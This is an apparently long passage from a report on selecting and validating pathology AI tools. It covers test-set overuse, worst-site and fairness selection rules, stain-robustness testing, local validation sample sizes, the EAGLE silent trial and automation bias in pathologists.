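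Models usually make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers of ordinary photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If the correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate $\rho$ at 0.36 for the photograph classifiers. At that value, the best of the 20 pathology models would be expected to score 96.5%. Pathology foundation models often share training methods and sometimes slides, so their errors may overlap more. A correlation of 0.75 would lower the expected score to 95.9%.

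Even when the models' errors overlap, their scores still depend partly on which slides happen to be in the test set. If the 500 slides are unusually easy, all the models will score well. In Møllersen and Holsbø's simulations, overlapping errors lowered the average inflation but barely changed the upper end of its likely range.

The effect can be large when few patients have the disease. In a public melanoma detection contest, where under 2% of the images showed melanoma, the winning AUC was 0.949. Møllersen and Holsbø estimate that the best entrant's real AUC was nearer 0.899, although their method assumes independent errors and so probably overcorrects. Large leads on large test sets can be real. In a contest to recognise cassava leaf diseases, the winner scored 91.3% and the runner-up 90.4% on about 15,000 images, and Møllersen and Holsbø conclude that luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

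Even a small correction matters for the hospital network. If A was the best of many candidates and its true sensitivity is 96%, it misses 80 cancers in the good case instead of 60. A is then the better choice only if $p$ is below 8%.

Judging a model by its worst site produces the opposite error. Suppose a model truly finds 95% of cancers at each of ten sites, and the developer tests it on 100 cancers per site. The lowest of the ten results will be about 91% on average, just by chance. The worst-site rule therefore penalises a developer who tests at many small sites, compared with one who tests at two large ones. A's 82% could also be partly due to chance if it came from a small site.

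### Worst-group performance as an ethical rule

Researchers in medical imaging have worked on a closely related choice, in which the groups are patients of different age, sex or race instead of hospitals. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared three ways of selecting a model:

- the highest overall performance
- the best result for the worst-off group, among models on the Pareto front (where no group can do better unless another does worse)
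- the shortest distance to a "utopia point", an imaginary model that equals the best result found for every group

They tried these on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans but no pathology slides. Selecting by the worst-off group gave that group significantly better results than selecting by overall performance, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 against about 2.5. Overall AUC was not significantly worse. Protecting the worst-off group may therefore reduce overall AUC only slightly, if at all, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there is no loss.

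Zong and colleagues start their ethical argument from John Rawls's principle that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats those who do worst under it. They think this suits diagnosis better than requiring equal accuracy. Developers can achieve equality by making the tool worse for the group that had good results, which philosophers call levelling down and which helps nobody. Equality matters more, in their view, when one patient's gain is another's loss, as with intensive care beds. Both situations arise in pathology, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another, but when a tool sorts a pathologist's worklist, moving one patient up makes others wait longer.

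For hospitals, the strongest reason to look at the worst site is that small gains at large sites can offset large losses at a small one in an average. The patients at the small site didn't agree to this trade-off and probably don't know about it. But a hospital that strictly followed a worst-site rule would accept any loss elsewhere to help one more patient at the worst site, as with models C and D, which few people would defend. A hospital can avoid both extremes by setting a minimum accuracy for every site and choosing the most accurate model overall that meets it. It should check groups of patients as well as sites, because a tool can have similar averages at every site and still do badly for, say, younger patients at all of them.

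One study instead supports screening models for accuracy first, then choosing among the rest by another measure. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers and discarded those whose AUC was more than about 5% below that of the best ordinarily trained model. They then compared eight ways of choosing among the rest, over 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic. Choosing the model with the smallest in-house gap between patient groups did not work especially well. Choosing the one whose embeddings contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps on the outside data. Models with the best in-house balance of accuracy and fairness often did not have the best balance on outside data. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, models that were fairer in-house tended to be less fair on outside data.

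The equivalent in pathology would be to set a minimum accuracy and then choose the model that reveals least about the hospital. Nobody appears to have tested this for hospital signatures, but the choice of model would depend less on where the minimum is set. In the table of seven models, Virchow2 is the most robust choice at every accuracy minimum up to 63.9, whereas the robustness minimums produced four different winners. The models differ little in accuracy and a lot in robustness, so it is reasonable to screen them by accuracy and rank them by robustness. Without the accuracy minimum, the rule would favour weak models like DINOv2-B, which was trained on photographs.

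The 2022 review *Addressing Fairness Issues in Deep Learning-Based Medical Image Analysis* calls such selection strategies ideal and theoretical, and advises practitioners to choose according to actual clinical demands.

### When accuracy can decide and when robustness must

Accuracy can decide the choice if one laboratory prepares all the slides, one scanner digitises them, the laboratory has locked its process, and the model has passed a good local test. Locking the process means that dyes, scanner settings and software versions don't change without a new test. Every slide then carries much the same hospital signature, which doesn't help distinguish one patient from another. It can still raise or lower all the scores together, so the local test checks whether the threshold still fits. In the example of A and B, the test has lowered $p$ well below 15%, and choosing B would mean missing about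 40 more cancers a year to guard against something unlikely. But a locked process doesn't prevent biological shortcuts.

The hospital has to choose based on robustness if the tool will serve several sites, if other hospitals refer slides, or if it plans to change its equipment. A local test covers only the slides the hospital has today. Suppose the test lowers $p$ to 1% for the current scanner, but the hospital will replace that scanner after the first year of a five-year contract. If $p$ is 30% for the new scanner, the average over the contract is $(0.01+4\times0.30)/5$, or about 24%, so B is the better choice even though A passed the test. The hospital could also buy A for one year and test again, if the vendor agrees and switching is cheap.

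Robustness should also decide between models that do about equally well on local slides, because the more robust one offers protection with almost no loss of accuracy.

Accuracy and robustness have to be weighed for the specific task, because models' accuracy rankings can change between tasks. On slides of lung adenocarcinoma, Alber and colleagues report that Virchow2 predicts *KRAS* mutations with an AUC of 73.9%, against 65.4% for UNI2-h. For *STK11* mutations, UNI2-h leads by 88.8% to 82.4%. Averaged over 24 molecular tasks, the two models are within a point of each other. In the Oslo study, Hibou-L was the least accurate model on one task and the most accurate on the other.

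Robustness rankings are uncertain as well. Grisi and colleagues recommend weighing a model's median margin against the average margin of its worst tenth of tiles, and dropping any model that scores lower than another on both. On Camelyon, only Virchow2 and GenBio-PathFM remain. When they combine the ranks from three datasets, CONCH, CONCHv1.5, GenBio-PathFM and H-optimus-1 remain, and Virchow2 is dropped. A buyer can use such results to rule out models that do badly everywhere, such as Phikon-v2, but shouldn't give much weight to the order of the top five.

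A ranking of foundation models doesn't establish which finished tool is best. According to *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, the robustness of a slide-level result depends on the method that combines the tiles as well as on the foundation model. ComBat, a widely used batch-correction method, didn't consistently improve robustness across datasets. The buyer should therefore use its chosen rule to judge complete tools, including their thresholds.

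### Letting the tool abstain

A fragile model can become usable if it withholds its result on slides that look unlike those it was validated on and leaves those cases to a pathologist. Suppose A, at a site like its worst one, abstains on 400 of the 2,000 cancers, including 240 of the 360 it would have missed (again invented figures). It then misses 120 of the remaining 1,600. If pathologists find 95% of the other 400, they miss 20, which brings the total to 140 missed cancers, the same as for B. But they also have to read all the benign slides on which A abstains.

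This works only if the tool abstains on the slides it would otherwise get wrong. Its own confidence may not identify these slides reliably, since ordinary downstream models in the Oslo study sometimes gave one scan of a patient a very high score and another scan of the same patient a very low one. CRoMa margins can't identify them either, because calculating a margin requires the tile's true class, which is unknown for a new patient. A buyer comparing tools that abstain should ask how often each one abstains on slides from each site, because a tool can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easy cases.

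### Adopting no model

A selection rule always produces a winner, even if every candidate is worse than current practice. Suppose the network wants the tool to take over a first reading in which its pathologists currently miss 120 of the 2,000 cancers. B improves on that only if $100+40p<120$, so $p$ has to be below 50%. Combined with the earlier result, this means the network should choose A if $p$ is below 15%, B if it is between 15% and 50%, and neither if it is higher. But if the network keeps its current practice and the good case holds, its pathologists will miss 60 cancers that A would have found.

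A model is least likely to improve on current practice when it is used away from the place where it was developed. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* compares AI with clinicians across studies in real clinical settings. Overall, the AI models were 81.7% accurate and the clinicians 77.8%. In cohorts from another city or country, the AI models were 74.1% accurate and the clinicians 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures aren't specific to pathology, and they compare AI with clinicians, while most pathology tools are meant to assist them. Still, a hospital far from where a model was developed shouldn't assume that the published advantage will apply there.

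The hospital should make the same comparison for its worst-served patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on five datasets and found larger gaps between patient groups than board-certified radiologists showed. A tool like that could raise a hospital's average accuracy and still leave some patients worse off than without it. If every candidate leaves some patients worse off, or if the hospital has too few local slides to estimate $p$, it can postpone buying and collect the slides it needs to decide.

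## What evidence should be required before clinical use?

While developing a tool, the supplier produces much of the evidence a hospital needs. The hospital should ask for that evidence first, then test the tool on its own stored cases, and only then run it on live cases, because each stage takes more staff time and money than the last.

### What the supplier should hand over

| What to ask for | What it can reveal | What it misses |
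|---|---|---|
| Number of training slides by hospital, scanner and diagnosis | a diagnosis that came mostly from one hospital | shortcuts unrelated to the hospital |
| Foundation model, its version and its pretraining collections | test slides that were also pretraining slides, or a model changed since validation | whether the downstream model relies on the hospital signature |
| Sensitivity and specificity at each outside site, at the product's own threshold | a site where the tool does badly, or where the threshold doesn't fit | problems specific to the buyer's laboratory |
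| Results for the same glass slides on several scanners | results that depend on the scanner | differences in fixation, cutting and staining |
| Results within clinical subgroups, such as tumour grade, MSI status or age | biological shortcuts and unequal accuracy | confounders that nobody recorded |
| An audit of the training data | recorded properties that could serve as shortcuts | unrecorded properties, and whether the model uses any of them |

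A list of training hospitals is of little use without the diagnoses from each, because one hospital may have supplied nearly all the cancers. The supplier should also give the number of cancers at each outside site, so the buyer can judge whether a poor result there might be due to chance. If the supplier has only a pooled figure, the buyer can't tell how bad the worst site was and should assume a higher risk.

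### Auditing the training data

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure the two conditions for a shortcut separately: how well a property predicts the label, and how well a model can detect it in the image. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls its method G-AUDIT. For each recorded property $A$ and label $Y$, it calculates

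$$\text{utility}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Utility is therefore the uncertainty about the diagnosis that disappears once the property is known, and the method also corrects it for chance. In the example of hospitals A and B, with 90% and 10% cancers, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the hospital's utility is about 0.53. If both hospitals had the same share of cancers, it would be zero.

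To measure the second quantity, detectability, the program trains a network to predict the property from the images. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a network trained on the others, then calculates how much the predictions reveal about the true values. If most cancers came from hospital A, the network could guess the hospital just by recognising cancer. To prevent this, the program can train one network on the cancers and another on the benign images.

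In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year and the image's height and width had the highest combined scores, with utilities of about 0.05 and detectabilities of 0.86 to 0.89. Image size correlates with the camera and the clinic, and a network could still infer the original size after the team resized all the photographs to the same dimensions. Skin colour was fairly detectable (0.42), but its utility was zero.

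A utility of only 0.05 can reflect a large difference between hospitals. Two hospitals of equal size would have roughly that value if 63% of one's slides and 37% of the other's showed cancer. To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the images, vary how closely it follows the diagnosis, and train a model at each setting. They then test the model on images where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities found in the skin data, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark is always visible and its link to the diagnosis is completely reversed.

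Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on skin images, clinical notes and intensive-care records, but not on tissue slides. The hospital would almost certainly be highly detectable on slides, because linear probes identify it so well from embeddings. A buyer can calculate the hospital's utility from the table of slides by hospital and diagnosis, without seeing any images. The buyer should do the same for the test data, because a model that relies on the shortcut can still score well on a test set with the same imbalance.

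A pathologist has to go through the list and say which properties belong to the disease, because the audit can't distinguish these from shortcuts. The shape of the nuclei, for example, would also score high on both measures, but a cancer detector should use it.

### Testing a tool against other stains

A supplier can test how staining variation affects a finished tool without restaining any tissue. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* describes a three-step method for doing this.

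1. **Choose the target stains.** The team measured the colours and amounts of haematoxylin and eosin in PLISM images, for 11 staining procedures on seven slide scanners. From these 77 combinations they chose a pale and a dark stain, one in which the two dyes have very similar colours, and one in which the colours are far apart.
2. **Measure the test slides.** For each slide, the program samples ten tiles, estimates the same quantities and takes the median. It uses the equation that stain normalisation uses, with a third term for colour that neither dye explains.
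3. **Recolour the slides and run the tool.** The program gives every test slide each of the four target stains. For the pale and dark versions it changes only the amounts of dye, and for the other two only the colours. The tester calculates the AUC on the original slides and on each version, and subtracts the lowest of the five values from the highest.

A tool with AUCs of 0.90, 0.89, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.86 would have a range of 0.05.

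The team applied this to 306 models that detect MSI in colorectal cancer, using slides from 738 patients. They had trained 300 of the models, 100 on each of three foundation models, varying the random seed and the selection of TCGA hospitals. AUC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911 across models. Each model's AUC also varied across stains, with a range between 0.007 and 0.079. More accurate models were slightly more stable, but the correlation between AUC and the range across stains was weak (−0.28).

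Only ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a range below 0.03. Seven used UNI2-h, two used H-optimus-1 and none used Virchow2, although Virchow2 scores higher than UNI2-h on both PathoROB and Plismbench. The tenth was a published model built on CTransPath, an older and less robust foundation model. A supplier therefore can't replace this test with its foundation model's robustness score. The ten models' results are probably slightly better than they would be on new patients, since the team picked them from 306 candidates using the same patients.

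A uniform shift in scores doesn't change the AUC, so a buyer should also ask for sensitivity and specificity at the product's threshold under each stain. The simulation leaves out fixation, section thickness, folds and focus, and it is less accurate on blood and dead tissue.

The four targets may not cover a particular laboratory either. The angle between the two dye colours in the equation was 23.6° for some test slides, but at most 15.9° for the targets. The protocol's developers advise laboratories to measure their own slides across staining batches, reagent lots and scanners, and to test tools at the edges of that range. If the range is too wide, a laboratory can start by adjusting its staining procedure, which is cheaper to change than a scanner. In the PLISM images, dye colours varied more between staining procedures than between scanners, but dye amounts varied slightly more between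 scanners.

### Setting the requirements in advance

A buyer who sets requirements after seeing the results can find a reason to accept a favourite model. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing a robustness specification for each task before testing. The specification lists the situations most likely to make the model fail in use, along with the cause of each failure and the measure of performance that must be maintained. The paper's example for software that reports on MRI scans includes data from the four largest scanner manufacturers, common imaging artefacts and images that aren't MRI scans. The example lets the software decline to answer if image quality is too low.

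A review of more than 50 biomedical foundation models found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was similar performance on several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models, but this shows little about robustness if nobody knows how the datasets differ. Developers had tested only 9.8% of the models on data from outside sites.

Xian and colleagues don't give numerical limits. For a tool that flags cancer in prostate biopsies, a specification might look like this (the numbers are invented):

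| Situation | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 300 slides scanned on the old and new machines | the flag changes on at most 3% of slides |
| Palest and darkest local stain | local slides recoloured to both extremes | sensitivity falls by at most 2 points |
| Very small tumours | 150 cores with less than 1 mm of cancer | sensitivity of at least 90% |
| Blurred slides or other tissue | 50 slides of each | the tool withholds its result on at least 95% |

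Each row is tied to a consequence for patients, unlike a minimum robustness index. But a specification, like a stratified test, covers only failures that someone expected. Xian and colleagues want professional communities to agree on specifications, so hospitals wouldn't each have to set their own limits.

### Testing on local cases

A supplier's test results can't cover the buyer's own formalin, dyes and scanner. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) describes how the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested a prostate cancer tool from Ibex Medical Analytics on its own slides before adopting it. The department selected 318 slides from its archive, 214 benign and 104 malignant, and deliberately included tiny tumours, unusual variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer. One pathologist reviewed every diagnosis.

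The tool rated 91% of the malignant slides as having a high probability of cancer and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high. The department reported a sensitivity of 100%, which counts both high and medium ratings as flags, and a specificity of 99%, which counts only high ratings. If only high ratings count, sensitivity is 91%. If medium ratings count too, specificity depends on how many benign slides were rated medium, which Albert doesn't report. A laboratory should state sensitivity and specificity for the threshold at which its pathologists will act.

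Testing a tool on selected difficult slides is a good way to find out whether it recognises rare forms of cancer. It doesn't show how often the tool will fail in routine work, because people choosing slides tend to leave out those that are blurred, folded or nearly empty. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), removing the slides whose artefacts hid the tissue most severely raised the lung cancer model's AUC from 0.860 on 519 TCGA slides to 0.918.

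A hospital avoids selection bias by taking every eligible case from a set period and counting the slides on which the tool gives no result. It can test selected rare cases separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the test set with the patients it is meant to represent, for example in age, diagnosis and scanner. Subsets also need checking, because if the hospital scanned most of its older patients' slides on one machine, the scanner could explain a difference in the tool's results between age groups.

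The threshold has to stay fixed during the test. A hospital that adjusts it to get better results needs to test the adjusted tool on new cases.

### How many cancers are enough?

Suppose a tool finds 57 of 60 local cancers, or 95%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

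where $\hat p$ is the observed sensitivity, $n$ is the number of cancers and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The last column below applies the interval to the network with 2,000 cancers a year:

| Cancers found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Cancers missed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 86% to 98% | 34 to 274 |
| 133 of 140 | 90% to 98% | 49 to 199 |
| 285 of 300 | 92% to 97% | 61 to 162 |

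All three tests have the same headline result, but the first could come from a very good tool or from one that misses about one cancer in seven. In the earlier example, 50 cancers were enough to help distinguish a sensitivity of 97% from one of 82%, but detecting smaller differences takes many more. If a hospital requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 90%, a tool with a true sensitivity of 95% has only about an even chance of passing a test on 140 cancers. The hospital needs roughly 240 cancers to raise that chance to 80%.

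The formula assumes independent cases. If a laboratory tests $n$ slides, $m$ from each patient, and results from the same patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of slides is $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. With five cancerous cores from each of 60 men and a correlation of 0.3, 300 slides carry about as much information as 136 independent ones.

Benign slides are usually plentiful, so the number of cancers needed determines how many slides to test. If one slide in five contains cancer, finding 300 cancers takes about 1,500 consecutive slides. A laboratory can save work by collecting consecutive cancers from a longer period than consecutive benign slides. The test set then has a higher proportion of cancers than usual, so the laboratory has to use its normal case mix to calculate the share of flagged slides that contain cancer.

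### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live cases without showing the results to the people treating the patients. The slides didn't exist when the developer finished the model, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it. The trial also tests the connections between scanner, laboratory records and software. Some slides may never reach the tool, for instance, or the result may arrive after the pathologist has signed the report.

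Patients are safe from the tool's errors during a silent trial, but the hospital still needs a plan for disagreements. If the tool flags a cancer that the pathologist didn't report, someone outside the treating team should review the slide quickly. Reviewing only disagreements makes the tool look better than it is, because cancers that both the tool and the pathologist missed stay hidden. The hospital can estimate how many there are by having a second pathologist reread a random sample of the cases that both called benign. A silent trial can't show how pathologists will respond once they see the tool's results.

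### A lung cancer model from validation to live use

EAGLE, a model developed by Campanella and colleagues, illustrates all these stages. It predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung adenocarcinoma has a mutation in the *EGFR* gene, which determines the choice of first treatment. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where the team ran the trial, uses a rapid genetic test and then full sequencing. The rapid test found 91.8% of the mutations in 1,685 earlier patients, but it sometimes leaves too little tissue for sequencing. EAGLE is meant to replace some of the rapid tests but not the sequencing.

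The team started with Prov-GigaPath and trained the whole model, including the foundation model's weights, on 5,174 Memorial Sloan Kettering slides. They then tested it with sequencing as the reference:

| Test | Slides or scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation, all samples | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Internal validation, primary tumours only | part of the above | 0.90 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, on three scanners | 241 to 294 per scanner | 0.870 to 0.884 |
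| TCGA | 519 | 0.860 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
| Pretrial cases, primary tumours only | 374 | 0.896 |
| Silent trial, primary tumours only | 197 | 0.890 |

EAGLE's AUC was higher in live use (0.890) than in validation (0.847) because the live trial excluded metastases, on which the model had reached only 0.75. Its performance on primary tumours was stable, with comparable AUCs of 0.90, 0.896 and 0.890. Restricting the trial to primary tumours was a sensible use of the subgroup results, but it means that the trial provides no support for using EAGLE on metastases.

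Campanella and colleagues summarise the external results as an AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 slides. They count most Mount Sinai slides three times, once per scanner, and include two scans of each Munich slide. The overall figure also does not show that the AUC was about a tenth lower in Gothenburg. Gothenburg had 95 slides, so some of this gap could be chance. If 15 of the tumours had the mutation, for example, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.92. A hospital in Sweden would still want more local data before relying on the average.

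Besides AUCs and correlations, a buyer should ask what share of patients get a different result when the scanner changes. EAGLE was tested on 224 Mount Sinai slides, each scanned on Aperio, Pramana and Philips machines. The correlation between scores was 0.94 for Aperio and Pramana but only 0.83 for Philips and either of the others, while the AUCs were nearly the same. Neither measure would change if one scanner raised all the scores slightly, but EAGLE's thresholds are so close to 0 and 1 that a small shift could move many patients across them.

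Each of EAGLE's operating points has two thresholds. Patients who score below the lower one count as negative, those who score above the upper one count as positive, and neither group needs the rapid test. Patients who score in between still get the rapid test. The team set three pairs of thresholds on the pretrial cases and kept them unchanged for the silent trial, which ran from May to August 2024. In the table, the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, whether they come from EAGLE or the rapid test.

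| Thresholds | Negative predictive value, pretrial → silent trial | Rapid tests avoided, pretrial → silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 and 0.999 | 95.4% → 97.1% | 25% → 18% |
| 0.023 and 0.997 | 95.2% → 97.0% | 39% → 37% |
| 0.038 and 0.995 | 95.2% → 96.3% | 43% → 43% |

The rapid test alone had a negative predictive value of 95.4% in the earlier patients, so the combined procedure looks at least as good, and Campanella and colleagues conclude that it is not inferior. But with 197 patients, the interval for the last row runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, so the true value could be somewhat below that of the rapid test. (The intervals printed for positive results can't be used because they repeat those for negative results.) More than half the patients in that row would still have had the rapid test, so the figure doesn't measure EAGLE alone.

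In the live cases, tumours that EAGLE wrongly scored as very likely to have an *EGFR* mutation had alterations in related genes, such as *ERBB2*, *MET* or *ROS1*. The model apparently detects an appearance that several mutations share, much as other models mistake MSI for a *BRAF* mutation. This is one reason patients with a positive result still need sequencing before they receive a drug.

EAGLE's median time to a result was 44 minutes, compared with about two days for the rapid test and 18 days for sequencing. A silent trial of such a tool therefore has to continue for several weeks after the last patient, until the hospital has all the sequencing results to check the predictions against.

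The EAGLE trial took place in the hospital that had supplied all the training slides. It provides good evidence that the model still worked on new patients there, but the evidence for other hospitals comes from stored slides. EAGLE worked well on three scanners at Mount Sinai even though its foundation model, Prov-GigaPath, does poorly on PathoROB, perhaps because training EAGLE changed the foundation model's weights. Campanella and colleagues call for a trial in which EAGLE's results guide treatment, and they have published the weights so that other laboratories can test the model.

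### What professional bodies ask for

As of late 2025, American laboratories had to validate AI tools but had no formal guideline for doing so. Albert writes in the magazine of the College of American Pathologists (CAP), which accredits laboratories, that a laboratory must fully validate a tool even if the FDA has authorised it. A member of the CAP's AI committee advises validating AI tools at least as rigorously as ordinary laboratory tests, with extra attention to unusual cases, biases and changes in the patient population.

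The committee planned to submit an AI implementation guide to a journal in 2026. Until then, the main CAP document is *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper with 15 recommendations. Hanna, who chairs the committee, told Albert that there had been too few clinical validation studies for a formal guideline, but that the field was close to having enough.

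Federal rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, also leave the details open. According to a pathologist quoted by CAP Today, they apply to AI but don't specify a sample size or study design. They therefore don't settle whether a laboratory should test a tool on 60 cancers or 300. Newitt (2024) reports that parts of the CAP's existing requirements for genetic tests can serve as a guide for molecular tests based on machine learning.

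The CAP's accreditation checklists, revised in December 2025, include a new requirement to identify and control risks in advance. Laboratories should begin that process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow, according to *2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026). The requirement covers new AI tools, though it is not specific to AI. A laboratory could use a robustness specification to meet it.

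In the Digital Pathology Association's 2026 *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Silberman, Parwani and colleagues recommend validating the scanning process and the algorithm separately, comparing results between scanners, assessing accuracy and reliability in real-world settings, and describing clearly where a tool should not be used. Silberman told *The Pathologist* that adoption had outpaced the development of standards.

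Separate validation of the algorithm matters even when a laboratory has already validated its whole-slide imaging system. An older CAP guideline covers the imaging validation, and CAP Today's *CAP releases a new evidence-based guideline* describes its purpose as confirming that imaging systems are accurate enough for diagnostic work. Following that guideline shows that a laboratory's pathologists can diagnose from a screen, but not how an algorithm will read the same files. A model may not adjust to a slightly purple image as easily as a pathologist does.

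### What a small hospital can do

Memorial Sloan Kettering has 90 to 110 lung cancer cases a month that need *EGFR* testing. A hospital with ten would need at least 20 months to match the 197 patients in the silent trial, and the supplier might release a new version in the meantime. Small hospitals can reach useful numbers sooner by testing together, but what they learn depends on what they share:

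| Shared material | What each hospital's result tests |
|---|---|
| Image files | whether the software is installed correctly |
| Glass slides, which each hospital scans | the local scanner as well |
| Tissue blocks, which each hospital cuts, stains and scans | local cutting and staining as well |

Image files are the easiest to share, but hospitals running the same model version on the same files should all get the same answers, no matter how much their own slides differ. Even shared tissue blocks don't test local fixation, so each hospital still needs some cases it has prepared from start to finish.

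Hospitals can also pool results from their own patients. Suppose five hospitals test the same tool on 60 cancers each and it finds 285 of the 300. The pooled interval is 92 to 97%, narrower than any of them could have achieved alone. But the tool may have found 59 cancers at each of four hospitals and only 49 at the fifth. The fifth hospital's own interval is 70 to 89%, so it should reject the tool or find the cause, while the others can go ahead. Pooling works best for hospitals with the same scanner and similar stains. They can check whether their stains are similar by comparing measurements from the three-step protocol.

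The protocol's developers also suggest sharing reference sets across institutions and countries to define minimum requirements for robustness. A small hospital could then ask a supplier for results on the stains closest to its own, and use its few local cases to check whether those results hold.

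## Can pathologists and monitoring catch what selection missed?

Local tests and a silent trial cover only the slides a hospital has so far, so they will miss some faults. A common reply is that this matters little because a pathologist checks every result. The FDA reasoned similarly when it authorised Paige Prostate, a tool that points out the spot on a prostate biopsy most likely to contain cancer. The agency named wrong results as the main risk and the pathologist's own evaluation as one safeguard against them. In the supporting study, the tool improved pathologists' detection of cancer by 7.3% on average. In *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (2023), 18 pathologists also detected prostate cancer more accurately with AI.

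Average gains don't show what happens on the slides a tool gets wrong. The pathologist may find the same slides difficult, or may accept wrong advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

### Correct judgements overturned

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts repeated the task at least two weeks later, this time with an AI estimate shown. The AI was a working program trained on one breast cancer dataset. It was accurate on about half the images and far off on many others, because most of them came from other datasets. Its mistakes therefore resembled those of a fragile model at a new hospital.

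With AI, the experts' average error in estimating the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. But laboratories often need to know only whether a sample has enough tumour cells for genetic testing, and the result was less favourable when the estimates were judged against a 25% cut-off. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off, which corrected a mistake 29 times and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one 38 times.

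Those 38 cases, out of 560 estimates, give the study's 7% rate of automation bias. The 560 include all the images on which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among estimates where it could have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off for a quarter of the images, for example, the rate for those images would be at least 38 in 140, or 27%. But some experts might have changed their minds without AI, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often.

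Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common (19 of 280 estimates with and without the countdown), but it did make experts lean more on the AI. If $I$ is the expert's first estimate and $A$ the AI's, the final estimate is

$$F=(1-\omega)I+\omega A$$

where $\omega$ is the weight given to the AI. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Suppose an expert first says 32% and the AI says 18%. The final estimate is then 25.3% without time pressure and 24.4% with it, which is enough to cross the cut-off. The reversed judgements were also further from the truth under time pressure (28 points against 19), but with 19 cases in each group this could be chance.

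The experiment shows that realistic AI errors can mislead trained pathologists, but not how often this happens in practice. The participants were volunteers from a professional network, they had no clinical information, and no patient depended on their answers. A ten-second countdown poorly imitates the time pressure of a long worklist, and estimating a percentage is a different task from finding a cancer.

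### Evidence from other reader studies

In *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023), 69 pathologists did a similar task, estimating tumor cell fraction in ten images first alone and then with AI. They changed 69% of their estimates, and 71% of the changes brought them closer to the truth. On two images where the AI was off by more than six points, the pathologists' average estimate moved slightly away from the truth while their estimates moved closer together. Agreement between pathologists is therefore not a safe sign that a tool is working. Most of the AI's estimates were good, so the study provides little evidence about how pathologists respond to badly wrong advice.

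*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether pathologists catch a model's errors. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 throat biopsies with and without a model trained at one Paris hospital. With the model, they recognised 88.8% of invasive carcinomas, up from 82.7%. Going by its published sensitivity, the model missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Pathologists using the model missed those six in 19 of 48 readings (40%), compared with about 6% of readings for the other carcinomas.

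If the model and the unaided pathologists made errors independently, both would miss about 2.7% of carcinomas (15.4% × 17.3%). The actual share was 6.1%. Automation bias explains only part of the excess, because in 14 of the 19 readings the pathologist had also missed the carcinoma without AI. In the other five, the pathologist had found it without AI. The six slides had crushed tissue, awkward cuts or an unusual form of cancer.

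Wrong advice seems to do the most harm on hard cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists got 76% of the hardest liver cancer cases right on their own. With AI, they got 95% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. The cases that the AI got wrong may have been harder than the rest, so its advice may not have caused all of that drop.

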